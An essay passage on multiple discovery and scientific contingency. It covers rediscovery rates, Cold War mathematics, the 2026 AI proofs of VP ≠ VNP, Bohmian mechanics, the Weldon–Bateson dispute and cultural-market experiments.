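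Patents give the lowest rate of multiple discovery. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first inventor rather than the first applicant, so when two applications covered the same invention, the patent office had to rule on who invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 of these rulings from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that number by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period and gets 0.02%, even if every ruling concerned a true multiple.

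The estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because the studies count different things. A patent ruling requires two inventors who both apply and claim substantively the same invention, while Hill and Stein count teams working on closely related proteins. The looser count is probably more useful for the long-run question, since a rival who words a claim differently, or never applies, may still develop the idea. None of these studies covers moral or political arguments, where it would be harder to tell whether two people had made the same argument.

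Even the higher rates are far below what the lists suggest. If 2.9% of discoveries are multiples and every discovery is equally easy, the Poisson average is about 0.06, compared with 0.8 from the lists. Both numbers can be right if some discoveries have far more people pursuing them than others, and if the lists draw mainly on the popular ones.

### Twenty years or a hundred

All of these studies measure discoveries made at nearly the same time. The long-run effect of an early input depends on whether anyone else would eventually have made the discovery, and Clancy derives a rough answer. Suppose a project takes a year, and the chance that somebody else publishes the result in that year is 2–3%. If the researcher drops the idea and the others' chance stays the same in every later year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 67% at the lower rate (0.98²⁰) and 54% at the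 higher one (0.97²⁰). If the project takes two years and the 2–3% covers both of them, the range rises to 74–82%.

Over a century the same arithmetic gives a very different impression.

| Chance per year that someone makes the discovery | Still missing after 20 years | Still missing after 100 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 693 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 34 |
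| 3% | 54% | 5% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 |

At 2–3% a year, a lost discovery is usually delayed by about a generation, but at 0.1% the loss is close to permanent on any timescale a historian would consider. The disagreement among the studies therefore matters much more than the choice between 54% and 67%.

The calculation assumes a constant rate, but Clancy notes that the rate could rise or fall. Neighbouring results and better instruments may make a missed discovery easier with time. If the yearly chance of discovery starts at 2% and grows by a twentieth each year, 51% of such discoveries are still missing after 20 years, and almost none after a century. But the chance can also shrink as a field's older members retire and its students take up newer problems, until nobody works in the area of the missed discovery. If the chance instead shrinks by a twentieth each year, 77% are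 still missing after 20 years, and 67% are never made. This is the same effect as in the chain of generations where a view became harder to dislodge over time.

Applying one rate to every idea also makes rediscovery look more likely than it is. Suppose that one idea in ten has a 16% chance of being found each year and the other nine have a 1% chance. The average is 2.5%, in the middle of Clancy's range. If every idea had a 2.5% chance, about 8% would still be undiscovered after a century. With the mixture, 33% would be, because the high rate for a few ideas doesn't make the others any more likely to be found.

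### Why publication hides rediscovery

Later rediscovery would be better evidence, but publication makes it hard to observe. Once a result is in print, people who could have found it themselves are likely to hear of it, and they have little reason to spend years finding it again because credit and patents go to whoever was first. An easy discovery therefore leaves the same record as one that only a single person could have made, which is one paper and no repetitions. This makes Merton's claim about runners-up who drop out hard to test.

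Patents offer partial evidence, because inventors cannot see one another's applications for a time. In 2000 the American patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent, often years later. Lück and colleagues compared applicants from just before and just after the change. With earlier disclosure, 5–15% fewer later applications overlapped with pending ones. Some inventors seem to have repeated work because they could not have known about it, but most of the overlap remained when they could have looked.

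Clancy also estimates how many patented inventions someone else reinvents within a decade. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, examiners cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Based on what happened to other applications, he estimates that at most 57% of these rejections were serious enough to block the application. That implies that about 8% of inventions are reinvented per decade, or 0.8% a year. At that rate, 85% of missed inventions would still be missing after 20 years, and 45% after a century. He puts little weight on this estimate because it could be too low or too high. It omits people who gave up after searching the patent register, but includes people who copied an invention and tried to patent a variation.

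### Which ideas have a backup

More people look for important discoveries. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a protein's structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins with high predicted citations drew many more teams. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

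Hagstrom's survey fits this pattern, since scientists with more citations were more likely to report that someone had beaten them, even allowing for how much they had published. In the patent data, examiners who turned down later applicants more often cited valuable patents, such as those whose owners kept paying the renewal fees. The protein evidence is the strongest of the three because importance was measured beforehand. A citation count taken afterwards could be high partly because several teams were working on the subject and citing each other.

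If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, only 12% of such ideas are still missing after 20 years. Clancy uses the 10% as an illustration, not a measurement, but a rate near that would explain why the lists of famous multiples are so long even though the average rate is so low. He thinks losing almost any single contributor would change the details of scientific knowledge but leave its main body intact.

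He makes an exception for ideas whose importance shows only afterwards. These attract as few searchers as trivial ideas do, though a lot may depend on them. Mendel's work on peas looks like an example. Few of his contemporaries had a reason to count the offspring of hybrids, and 34 years passed before others reported similar findings. By Clancy's arithmetic, a 2% chance of rediscovery each year gives even odds of rediscovery within 34 years, though one case is no evidence for that rate. Early inputs are especially likely to belong to this group, because they arrive before most of the evidence that would show whether they matter.

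### Scientists cut off from one another

War and politics have sometimes kept scientists from learning what others had published, which makes it easier to see whether they would have made the same discoveries themselves. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences between the two sides largely ceased. The share of citations that went to work from the other side fell by 85%. The economists Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger translated the titles of scientific papers into English and scored how similar the papers were in topic. Before 1914, an American paper resembled its closest counterparts from Germany and its allies about as much as its closest American ones. The similarity between papers from opposing sides then fell every year until the war ended. It stopped falling after the war, but did not fully recover while relations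 remained poor.

Titles show what scientists chose to study, and a war changes this in ways apart from reducing contact, such as by causing different shortages of raw materials on each side. The study suggests that chemists in Berlin and Chicago soon stopped asking the same questions once they had less contact, which makes it less likely that each side would have duplicated the other's discoveries. It doesn't show that they would have given different answers to the same question.

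The Cold War lasted much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, economists who studied how the Soviet collapse affected American mathematicians, describe how far mathematics in the two countries had diverged by then. Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school in Moscow from the 1930s onwards, and his student Vladimir Arnold solved one of the problems David Hilbert had set in 1900 and opened up a new field, symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

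These stories support the view that a discovery can go unmade for decades in a large and capable community. But if nearly all Soviet ideas had been missing in America, their sudden arrival ought to have transformed American mathematics, and Clancy sees little sign that it did. The number of papers and the citations they received hardly changed. The most important ideas may have reached America anyway, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy suggests taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many had an American counterpart.

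At least one very important theorem had a second discoverer. Stephen Cook published it in North America in 1971, and Leonid Levin published essentially the same result in the Soviet Union two years later. The theorem gave rise to the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

### Whether it is the same discovery

Counting multiples requires deciding when two discoveries are the same. The historian Thomas Kuhn examined a much-quoted example, the conservation of energy, which textbooks credit to several people who worked in the 1840s, mostly without knowing of one another's work. Kuhn read what they had written at the time and found that they had not said the same thing. One was thinking about engines, another about the heat of the body, and some had only part of what later physicists called the law. The resemblance became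 clear once physicists had the finished principle and could look for its elements in the earlier work. Gregory Radick has raised similar doubts about the rediscovery of Mendel.

Kuhn's point makes it weaker evidence that a discovery was inevitable when several people seem to have made it independently. But it also weakens the case that the discovery wasn't inevitable, because later scientists can fit mismatched fragments together into the same law. The differences between the fragments matter in the long run only if they survive that process.

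Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and historians can trace the effects of the differences between their versions. Newton wrote rates of change with dots over the letters, while Leibniz used the notation dy/dx, which is easier to manipulate. British mathematicians kept using Newton's dots for about a century and fell behind their colleagues on the Continent. In the 1810s a group of young mathematicians in Cambridge campaigned for Leibniz's notation, and it replaced Newton's. Either man's work would have given mathematicians calculus without the other's, but the choice of notation, a much smaller matter, affected British mathematics for generations before its influence faded.

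People who separately make the same discovery are usually less independent than they seem, because they have read the same books and learned from the same teachers what counts as a good problem. Philosophers who think science could have turned out otherwise respond to lists of such discoveries by arguing that people within one research tradition may rediscover each other's results without showing that a different tradition would have reached them.

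### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI model's proof of a 1979 conjecture, and that OpenAI released another proof a few hours later. The conjecture concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables involve many more products, but the two numbers still differ only in the determinant's minus signs.

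Those signs make the determinant much easier to compute. A 20 × 20 table has more than two quintillion products, but they cancel in a way that lets the determinant be computed in a few thousand steps. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size n. Complexity theorists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP and consider it an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

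Both proofs establish the conjecture but differ in how many steps they show to be necessary. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the two bounds. Anthropic's is exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), or n raised to a power that grows like the cube root of log n. OpenAI's is exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), where the power grows like the fourth root of log n. Either power eventually exceeds any fixed number, which is all that Valiant's conjecture requires. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, far more than either bound.

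It is less clear how much the two proofs differ. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, wrote a day after the release that, from the little he understood, the techniques looked similar. Both proofs compress the calculation in some highly non-obvious way and then use diagonalization, an old method that constructs an object differing from every item on a list. Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes Anthropic's argument in more detail. The argument has two cases, and diagonalization handles only one of them, while the other depends on the rank of a matrix.

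Press accounts emphasize the differences more. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the routes as different. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and comes with 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, while OpenAI's has 30 pages and comes with 440,000 lines. OpenAI's paper also covers circuits that only approximate the permanent. The journalist 张 (2026) writes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, which is probably about right. Two proofs can differ in length, strength and scope and still share a central idea. Aaronson's impression, though early, is the only one of these assessments from an expert comparing the arguments.

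The close timing mostly reflects when the companies published rather than when they found their proofs, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that others were close to the result. If each company had been equally likely to finish at any moment of the same year, the chance of their finishing within 3 hours and 47 minutes of each other would have been less than one in a thousand. OpenAI much more likely already had its proof and published when it saw Anthropic's. 新智元 notes that OpenAI dates its own result to 6 November without giving evidence, and leaves the question of priority to mathematicians. Similarly, Darwin had kept his theory largely to himself for some twenty years before a letter from Wallace prompted him to publish.

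This was also the second such pair within a month. On 26 October both companies had announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size.

Independence is harder to establish for AI models than for Cook and Levin. Anthropic's paper lists more than a hundred references, including a manuscript by OpenAI. The citation does not show that the proof depended on the manuscript, but the two efforts were not isolated from each other. They also shared a large literature, which may have steered them the same way. From 2001 many human researchers hoped to prove Valiant's conjecture with geometric complexity theory, a programme that uses advanced algebra and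 geometry, but neither proof uses it. Mathematicians had already shown that the programme's original tool could not give a strong enough bound, so any model with access to that literature had the same reason to try something else.

A model may also have seen the answer itself. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. If the models worked these out afresh, they are a rare example of rediscovery after publication, which people almost never have a reason to attempt. But the models may instead have recalled the papers, and the solutions alone don't settle which happened.

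The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has raised a more direct concern, according to anaguma (2024), in *anaguma's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool Codex. When OpenAI researchers told Buckmaster that an internal model had proved a major result about the same equations, he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. (Newton's allies made a comparable charge against Leibniz, who had seen some of Newton's papers in London.)

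Still, if Anthropic had never worked on VP versus VNP, the proof would almost certainly have come soon anyway. Clancy's reasoning predicts this for a famous problem, stated precisely in 1979, whose importance nobody doubted. His assumption of a constant rate of discovery fits the case less well. At 2–3% a year, the chance of 47 years without a proof is 24–39%, so the long wait is unremarkable. But at the same rate, the chance of a further proof within any given 17 days, the interval between OpenAI's stated date and Anthropic's release, is only about one in a thousand. The rate must have risen steeply for both companies at the same time, once AI models became good enough. A missed discovery that another person would have taken decades to make may now come much sooner, provided that someone points a model at the question.

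Valiant posed the question that both models worked on. If he had never compared the permanent with the determinant in these terms, the two companies might have raced to settle some other problem. The two proofs are not evidence that anyone else would have thought to ask his question.

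## Whether successful science could have reached different results

If nobody had thought of Valiant's question, mathematicians would have no answer to it, rather than a different one. It is harder to say whether scientists could have studied the same things as ours, done equally well, and reached different conclusions. Hacking (2000) gave this question its usual form in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* If the results of an investigation are correct, would any other successful investigation "of roughly the same subject matter" have to "at least implicitly contain or imply the same results"? Inevitabilists say yes, and contingentists say no.

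To show that successful science could have reached different results, a rival theory has to cover the same subject as ours, be as successful, and conflict with what we believe. Trizio, in *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science*, remarks that nobody learns much by comparing our theory of planets with someone else's theory of plants, with foolish beliefs about planets, or with a theory that differs from ours only in its names for things. By "results" Hacking means theories and experimentally established facts and, according to Kinzel, excludes technology and the social consequences of science.

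Trizio also separates whether a rival science is possible from whether people could have reached it from where they started. Intelligent aliens might have a physics that is as good as ours and incompatible with it, but that no human community would ever have developed. An early influence on human inquiry could only have led to a rival that humans were able to reach.

### The case for inevitability

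The physicist Steven Weinberg, one of the few open defenders of inevitabilism, thought that the content of science depends much more on nature than on who happened to invent what. *Nature and history* (Bouterse 2016) describes the mechanism he proposed. People feel intense pleasure when they find a good explanation, as when Newton explained the orbits of the planets. Scientists keep the theories and methods that give this pleasure and drop the others, so their experience of the world gradually trains them, wherever they began. Weinberg expected physicists to eventually reach a final theory that applies to everything.

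Bouterse objects that wrong theories please people too. Ptolemy, whose astronomy put the Earth at the centre, wrote that tracing the movements of the stars made him feel he was dining with Zeus. Weinberg could rely on failed predictions instead of pleasure, since they count against a theory however much people like it. But a failed prediction shows only that something is wrong, and two communities might revise their theories differently in response to the same failure.

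The philosopher Howard Sankey's view is more modest. He accepts that single investigations can go wrong and that luck affects which evidence scientists have, as Martin (2013) reports in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* For example, geologists accepted continental drift only after the US Navy had started funding research on the ocean floor to help its submarines. Sankey expects such accidents to cancel out over many investigations. As in Golub and Jackson's model, errors cancel out only if they are independent, and scientists who learned from the same textbooks and use the same instruments may make the same ones.

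Allan Franklin, who writes on the history of physics, points to disputes that experiments ended. Measurements made physicists give up the idea that the laws of nature treat left and right alike, and made some give up their belief in an unusually heavy neutrino. Harry Collins thinks that nature contributes very little to such disputes. Bouterse quotes his calculation that one supernova's burst of gravitational waves would have taken up 0.00000000013% of half a century of argument, or about two thousandths of a second. But in 2015 a signal that lasted a fifth of a second convinced nearly all physicists that they had detected gravitational waves. Those waves were far weaker than the ones in the early reports that Collins studied. If physicists had accepted those reports in the 1970s, they would probably have had to reject them by now.

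### Pickering's physics without quarks

The sociologist Andrew Pickering argued in *Constructing Quarks* (1984) that twentieth-century physics could have been just as successful without the concept of quarks, the particles that physicists now believe make up protons and neutrons. In his view, the facts that physicists test their theories against aren't fixed. When an experiment gives an unexpected reading, they can revise the theory, change their account of how the detector works, rebuild the detector or analyse the data differently. They keep adjusting until all of these work together, which Trizio calls a robust fit. Physicists who had made different adjustments might have arrived at a different fit.

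Pickering concludes that particle physicists "never seem to have been obliged to make the decisions they did". He also considers whether the effects of such decisions disappear in the long run, and says that nothing in his analysis suggests they do (quoted in Aylward 2019, *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*).

The answer depends a lot on how we measure success. As Hacking describes the view, a physics without quarks would have succeeded by standards that developed along with it, just as ours succeeds by its own. Equal success is then fairly easy to achieve, because each community judges its work by its own standards. A stricter test would use a standard that both communities care about, such as whether engineers can build working devices with the theory. Pickering's history is good evidence that physicists had real choices at many points,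 but much weaker evidence that a physics built on the other choices would have kept up with ours for fifty years.

### The demand for a rival science

Physicists tend to answer such claims with, in Hacking's phrase, "put up or shut up". If physics could have done as well without quarks, contingentists should produce that physics. In the philosopher Léna Soler's reconstruction of this reasoning, which Aylward reproduces, the only convincing evidence for contingentism would be an actual rival that is genuine science, addresses similar questions and has equal value. On this reasoning, contingentism has no plausibility for now because nobody has supplied such a rival, and inevitabilism, which most people already take for granted, is safe.

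Kidd (2015), in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility*, replies that nobody could meet this demand. Building a science takes a large community, a lot of money and a long time. A few philosophers can't build an alternative, and their failure to do so doesn't show that one couldn't exist. Kidd also thinks that inevitabilists claim more than they can know. To establish that a result was inevitable, they would have to establish that the questions, concepts, instruments and institutions that led to it were inevitable too. If they say only that the result was bound to follow once all of these were in place, they have conceded most of what contingentists want.

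Kidd is right about the demand, but how right depends on the field. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a field has an equally good rival that could be developed. If there was only a 5% chance that anyone would have developed such a rival by now, seeing none lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to just under 49%. If the chance was 80%, the probability falls to 17%. The demand therefore has almost no force against an alternative particle physics, but a good deal of force against an alternative that two or three people could work out on paper.

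Aylward reports that the philosopher Hasok Chang proposes trying to avoid an accepted result to see how hard that is. If even non-experts can come up with a workable alternative, the accepted result was not inevitable. If a serious effort fails, scientists learn that the result is hard to avoid with that much effort. Chang thinks that eighteenth-century chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release, sooner than they needed to.

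Soler adds that scientists usually back one theory at a time, so its rivals lose students and funding before anyone knows how good they could have become. She also objects that inevitabilists can dismiss any rival by saying it was only temporarily as good. This objection is less persuasive, at least for anyone interested in the long run, because they want to know whether the rival would have stayed as good.

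Kidd concludes from this that everyone should be a contingentist and should ask only how strong a contingentist to be. This conclusion is too strong. Historians have plenty of evidence that chance affected how science developed, but the disputed claim is that people could have reached a different and equally successful science. By Kidd's own standard, nobody is in a position to know that either. Aylward's view that neither side should get the benefit of the doubt is better.

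### What a claim of contingency has to specify

"Science could have been different" is too vague to judge. Martin distinguishes five things that someone might mean by it.

| What might have been different | Example |
|---|---|
| Everyday events | The Bragg family goes into sheep shearing instead of physics, which sets back X-ray crystallography |
| Institutions and culture | Congress pays for a giant particle collider, and physicists find the Higgs boson earlier, in the United States |
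| Methods | Geneticists choose some other organism than the fruit fly for their experiments |
| Interpretations | Physicists understand the same quantum equations in another way |
| Theories | German physicists live through a calmer decade than the 1920s and never give up on deterministic laws |

Aylward notes that inevitabilists can accept most of these differences as long as the resulting theories are the same. Martin also asks what the outcome depended on. Two historians may agree that geneticists could have chosen another organism, while one attributes the choice to money and the other to the habits of a single laboratory.

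A claim must also be about a particular result at a particular date. Someone can think that biology could have done without genes but physics could not have done without electrons, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other. A result may also become harder to avoid over time. A colleague of Kidd's suggests that the Allied victory was not inevitable in early 1939 but was by late 1944. A claim is therefore useful here only if it specifies what changed early on and when, which result would have come out differently and by how much, what counts as equal success, and how long the difference would have lasted.

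Aylward recommends studying one episode at a time and doubts that a general verdict will ever emerge. The method is sensible, but many episodes together could still show a pattern, as Hill and Stein's count of competing protein teams did.

### Quantum mechanics with definite positions

The physicist and philosopher James Cushing comes closest to meeting the demand for a rival, because his rival exists. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, ψ, which changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. On the Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Niels Bohr, an electron has no definite position until someone measures it, and |ψ|² gives the probability of finding it in each place. In 1952 David Bohm published a version in which the electron always has a definite position. In the simplest case, a single particle of mass m moves with velocity

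v = (ħ/m) × Im(∇ψ/ψ)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇ψ describes how ψ varies from place to place, and Im means the imaginary part. The wave guides the particle. If an experimenter fires electrons at a barrier with two slits, each electron goes through one slit while its wave goes through both, and the wave steers it towards the bright bands on the screen behind.

Bohm's version makes the same predictions as the standard one, because if the electrons' starting positions follow |ψ|², the velocity rule guarantees that their positions follow it at every later time. Trizio explains that Bohm's version also removes the special role of observation. A particle's velocity in Bohm's version can depend on where distant particles are at that instant, but the standard theory is non-local too.

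Cushing argues that physicists could have had all of this in the 1920s. They already had the theoretical means to get the few further results they needed, including a proof that the instantaneous collapse of the wave function doesn't conflict with relativity's ban on faster-than-light signals. Most physicists then had been trained in classical physics and would have found Bohm's picture easier to accept. In his account, a change in the order in which a handful of people had their ideas would have been enough for the Copenhagen interpretation to arrive second and look bizarre.

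However, Louis de Broglie presented an early version of the theory to the leading physicists in 1927 and gave it up soon afterwards when they criticised it. This doesn't refute Cushing, because Bohm later had answers that de Broglie lacked, but it does mean that presenting the theory early would not have been enough to win acceptance.

Even if Cushing is right, chemists would still calculate the same bond energies and engineers would still build the same lasers, but physicists would hold different beliefs about the world the equations describe. If Hacking's "results" are equations and predictions, Bohm's theory contains the same ones, so the case doesn't refute inevitabilism. If they include what exists and how it behaves, the case is probably the best counterexample anyone has. Soler takes it as a counterexample, while Martin classes it as a difference of interpretation.

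The choice could still have affected later research. Bohm's papers greatly impressed the physicist John Bell, who went on to ask whether any theory with the same predictions had to be non-local. In 1964 he proved that it did, under fairly mild assumptions. Physicists trained in Bohm's theory might have asked this decades earlier. They might also have had more trouble combining quantum mechanics with relativity, because the theory's instantaneous influences are hard to reconcile with relativity, and nobody knows whether they would have developed particle physics as quickly.

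When two interpretations of a theory predict the same observations, the one that gains an early lead can keep it for a very long time. No evidence gives people a reason to abandon the interpretation they already hold, so even slight pressure from textbooks and teachers is enough to keep it in the lead. The Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics had a lead of about 25 years when Bohm published his rival interpretation.

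### Genetics after Weldon

In the early 1900s two English biologists disagreed about how widely Mendel's findings in peas applied. William Bateson thought they were the basis for a new science of heredity, while W. F. R. Weldon, a professor at Oxford, thought they were a special case. Mendel had sorted his peas into yellow and green, but in 1902 Weldon published a photograph of peas in every shade between the two. He argued that Mendel's patterns were so tidy because Mendel had first bred other variation out of his plants. Mendel called a character dominant if it shows even in offspring that inherit it from only one parent. Weldon thought the same character could be dominant in some circumstances and not in others.

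Weldon and Bateson argued in public at a meeting in Cambridge in 1904. According to *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics*, the chairman eventually gave up and announced, "Let them fight it out!" Weldon died of pneumonia two years later, at 46, leaving a book on inheritance unfinished.

The historian Gregory Radick thinks that biology could have followed Weldon instead of Bateson. The central claim of his book on the dispute, as Endersby (2025) sums it up in *Gregory Radick, Disputed Inheritance*, is that people talk about genes as if they simply determined traits because Bateson out-talked Weldon, not because genes work that way. In the inherited condition phenylketonuria, for example, genes don't determine the outcome alone. Affected children can't break down phenylalanine, a substance in most protein that can damage their brains. The genes responsible follow Mendel's rules, but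 a child who gets very little phenylalanine avoids the damage. The biologist Peter Medawar pointed out that one could just as well call the condition environmental.

Jamieson and Radick (2017), in *Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum*, tested the kind of genetics course that might exist if Weldon had won. In autumn 2013, 28 humanities students at the University of Leeds attended nine lectures. In the first, Jamieson showed them the complex mix of genes, habits and circumstances behind heart disease and asked what "the gene for" it might be. She spoke of genes "involved in" a trait, never mentioned Mendel, and didn't cover patterns of inheritance until the seventh lecture. The comparison group was 28 biology students taking the university's ordinary introductory module, which has 33 lectures and starts with Mendel.

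Both groups filled in a questionnaire before and after. Each answer about the power of genes scored between −2 and +2, and a higher total meant a more determinist view. The Weldonian group's average fell from −3.87 to −6.75, a statistically significant change, while the other group's barely changed, from −4.46 to −4.29. A fall of nearly three points is roughly equivalent to each student moving one step away from determinism on three questions. Both groups improved by about one mark on a 16-question test of basic genetics, so the new emphasis doesn't seem to have stopped the Weldonian students from learning the basics.

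This is weak evidence, as Jamieson and Radick largely acknowledge. The groups differed in subject, year, teacher and length of course, and assignment was not random. The humanities students had read a sheet about the project's aims and may have guessed which answers the lecturer hoped for. The questions on determinism also did not measure one thing very consistently. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.47, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. There was no systematic follow-up to see whether the effect lasted.

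The starting scores fit poorly with Radick's view. Every biology student had studied biology to the end of school, compared with fewer than a fifth of the humanities students, yet the biology students were no more determinist. Both groups scored below zero on average, meaning they leaned against determinism before the teaching began.

Even a perfect trial would test only part of the historical claim. It could show that the order of teaching affects what students believe about genes, but not that Weldon's followers would have matched the geneticists' achievements. The students on the new course learned about DNA, mutations and chromosome maps, all of which came from a science that Mendelians had built. T. H. Morgan's group made the first such maps by following sharply distinct traits in fruit flies. Biologists who distrusted such traits might have taken much longer to make the maps.

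The Mendelians also knew Weldon's main point. In 1915 Morgan and his students wrote that every character results from hereditary factors reacting with one another and with the environment, but they then spent many pages on the factors. Biologists in the two histories might therefore have agreed on most of the facts and differed over which to emphasize. The emphasis on genes has lasted. In *Mendelian or Multifactorial?*, Schmid, Lee and colleagues found that undergraduate genetics assessments still focus on genes and rarely include the environment. The geneticist Aoife McLysaght credits Mendel with revealing the basis of heredity but suggests, in *The deceptive simplicity of mendelian genetics* (2022), that the apparent simplicity of his results has kept an oversimplified view alive. The emphasis may have lasted so long because teachers begin with Mendel's peas every year, repeating the early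 influence.

### Biology without Darwin

In Peter Bowler's alternative history, Darwin dies on the *Beagle*, and the biologists of the late nineteenth century believe in evolution towards a goal. Bouterse points out that Bowler nevertheless expects biologists to discover natural selection eventually, "because it does reflect an aspect of how nature actually works". Bowler therefore combines contingentism about the route science takes with inevitabilism about its eventual results, which Kidd, in *Other Histories, Other Sciences*, mentions as a position a contingentist might hold.

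The historical record supports Bowler's expectation. Around 1900, even with Darwin's book available, many biologists accepted evolution but doubted natural selection, and theories of goal-directed evolution were popular. These theories lost ground in the 1930s and 1940s, after geneticists had worked out mathematically how selection acts on small inherited differences. The geneticists did have Darwin's idea to start from, but breeders had practised selection for centuries, and it's hard to believe that biologists with a working theory of inheritance would have overlooked it for long. Without Darwin, the biology of 1959 might well have looked familiar, though different people would have been credited with it.

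Even the first part of Bowler's history requires that Wallace's version of the theory would have made little impression without Darwin's. Aylward mentions historians who think that somebody in Victorian Britain was bound to propose natural selection, because the idea of a competitive struggle suited a society of rising manufacturers. Even if they are right, the theory might have come much later had biology flourished somewhere else.

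### Which parts of science seem most open

Three episodes are not many to generalise from, and scholars picked them because they looked like places where science could have gone another way. Merton's list of multiple discoveries has the opposite selection bias. Nobody has drawn a random sample of a hundred established results and asked how close a rival came to displacing each one. Still, the three cases are consistent on some points.

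None of these examples changes a measured number. Bohm's followers would record the same spectra, and Weldon would count the same offspring from the same crosses. When contingentists press them, Hacking's physicists fall back on examples like the speed of light, and it's hard to see how people who could measure it well would settle for long on another value. Descriptions are less fixed. A heap of peas can fairly be described as yellow and green or as a range of shades, and the two descriptions suggest different ideas about what needs explaining.

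Equations seem almost as likely to appear in any successful science, though the evidence is weaker. Bohm's theory retains the Schrödinger equation, and Weldon's retains Mendel's ratios as a description of specially bred plants. But Bohm and Weldon already knew these results, so neither case shows that people who didn't know them would have found them.

Successful sciences seem able to differ more in their concepts. People have kept using the phrase "gene for" for a century after specialists explained what is wrong with it, partly because a geneticist can use it and still predict the outcome of a cross. Interpretations could differ most where they make the same predictions, because no experiment can distinguish between them.

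Hacking himself thinks the contingency lies in which questions people ask. A question makes sense only to people with certain concepts and interests, and nothing guarantees that anyone will have them. Once people ask it, he thinks, the answer does not depend on who they are. Two scientific communities could then develop enormously different sciences without contradicting each other, because they had answered different questions. None of the three cases tests this directly, but the American and Soviet mathematicians of the Cold War, who specialised in different problems, come close to an example.

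## How people influencing one another enlarges or corrects an early lead

American and Soviet mathematics provide only one comparison, and the two communities differed in much besides their early history. An experimenter can instead randomly assign people to separate groups, offer every group the same choices and let each develop on its own. If the groups still end up making very different choices, the difference must come from chance and from how members influenced one another.

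### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

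The choices of the visitors who saw no counts measure each song's quality, but only in the sense of what these people pick when they can't see what others picked. That is the right baseline for finding out what influence adds. In all eight worlds the hits were bigger and the flops did worse than among the independent visitors, and the hits differed from world to world. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

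In a second experiment the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds grew. Salganik and Watts (2009) later ran the market with a very different pool of participants and got similar results.

### Which party supports what

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the method to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They asked 2,271 Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements. The team had looked for subjects on which the parties had hardly any position yet, such as robot lawyers, great books and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that world had so far been more likely to agree with it, and in red if Republicans had. Participants in the other two worlds did not get this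 information.

Without the hint, the parties' rates of agreement differed by about 10 percentage points on an average statement. The hint widened the gap to 21 points among people who identified weakly with their party and 29 among those who identified strongly.

Chance largely determined which side each party took. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. In one world, most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while the reverse happened in four other worlds. Between any two worlds, the parties had swapped sides 49% of the time, so the parties' positions in one world predicted their positions in another no better than a coin toss.

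The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the worlds without hints correlated at only 0.18. (Elsewhere the paper gives this second figure as 0.43, still well below 0.67.) The early answers predicted those after the hundredth almost as well, at 0.65. But most of the first ten had already seen a colour when they answered, so we can't tell from the correlation how much depended on the first person or two.

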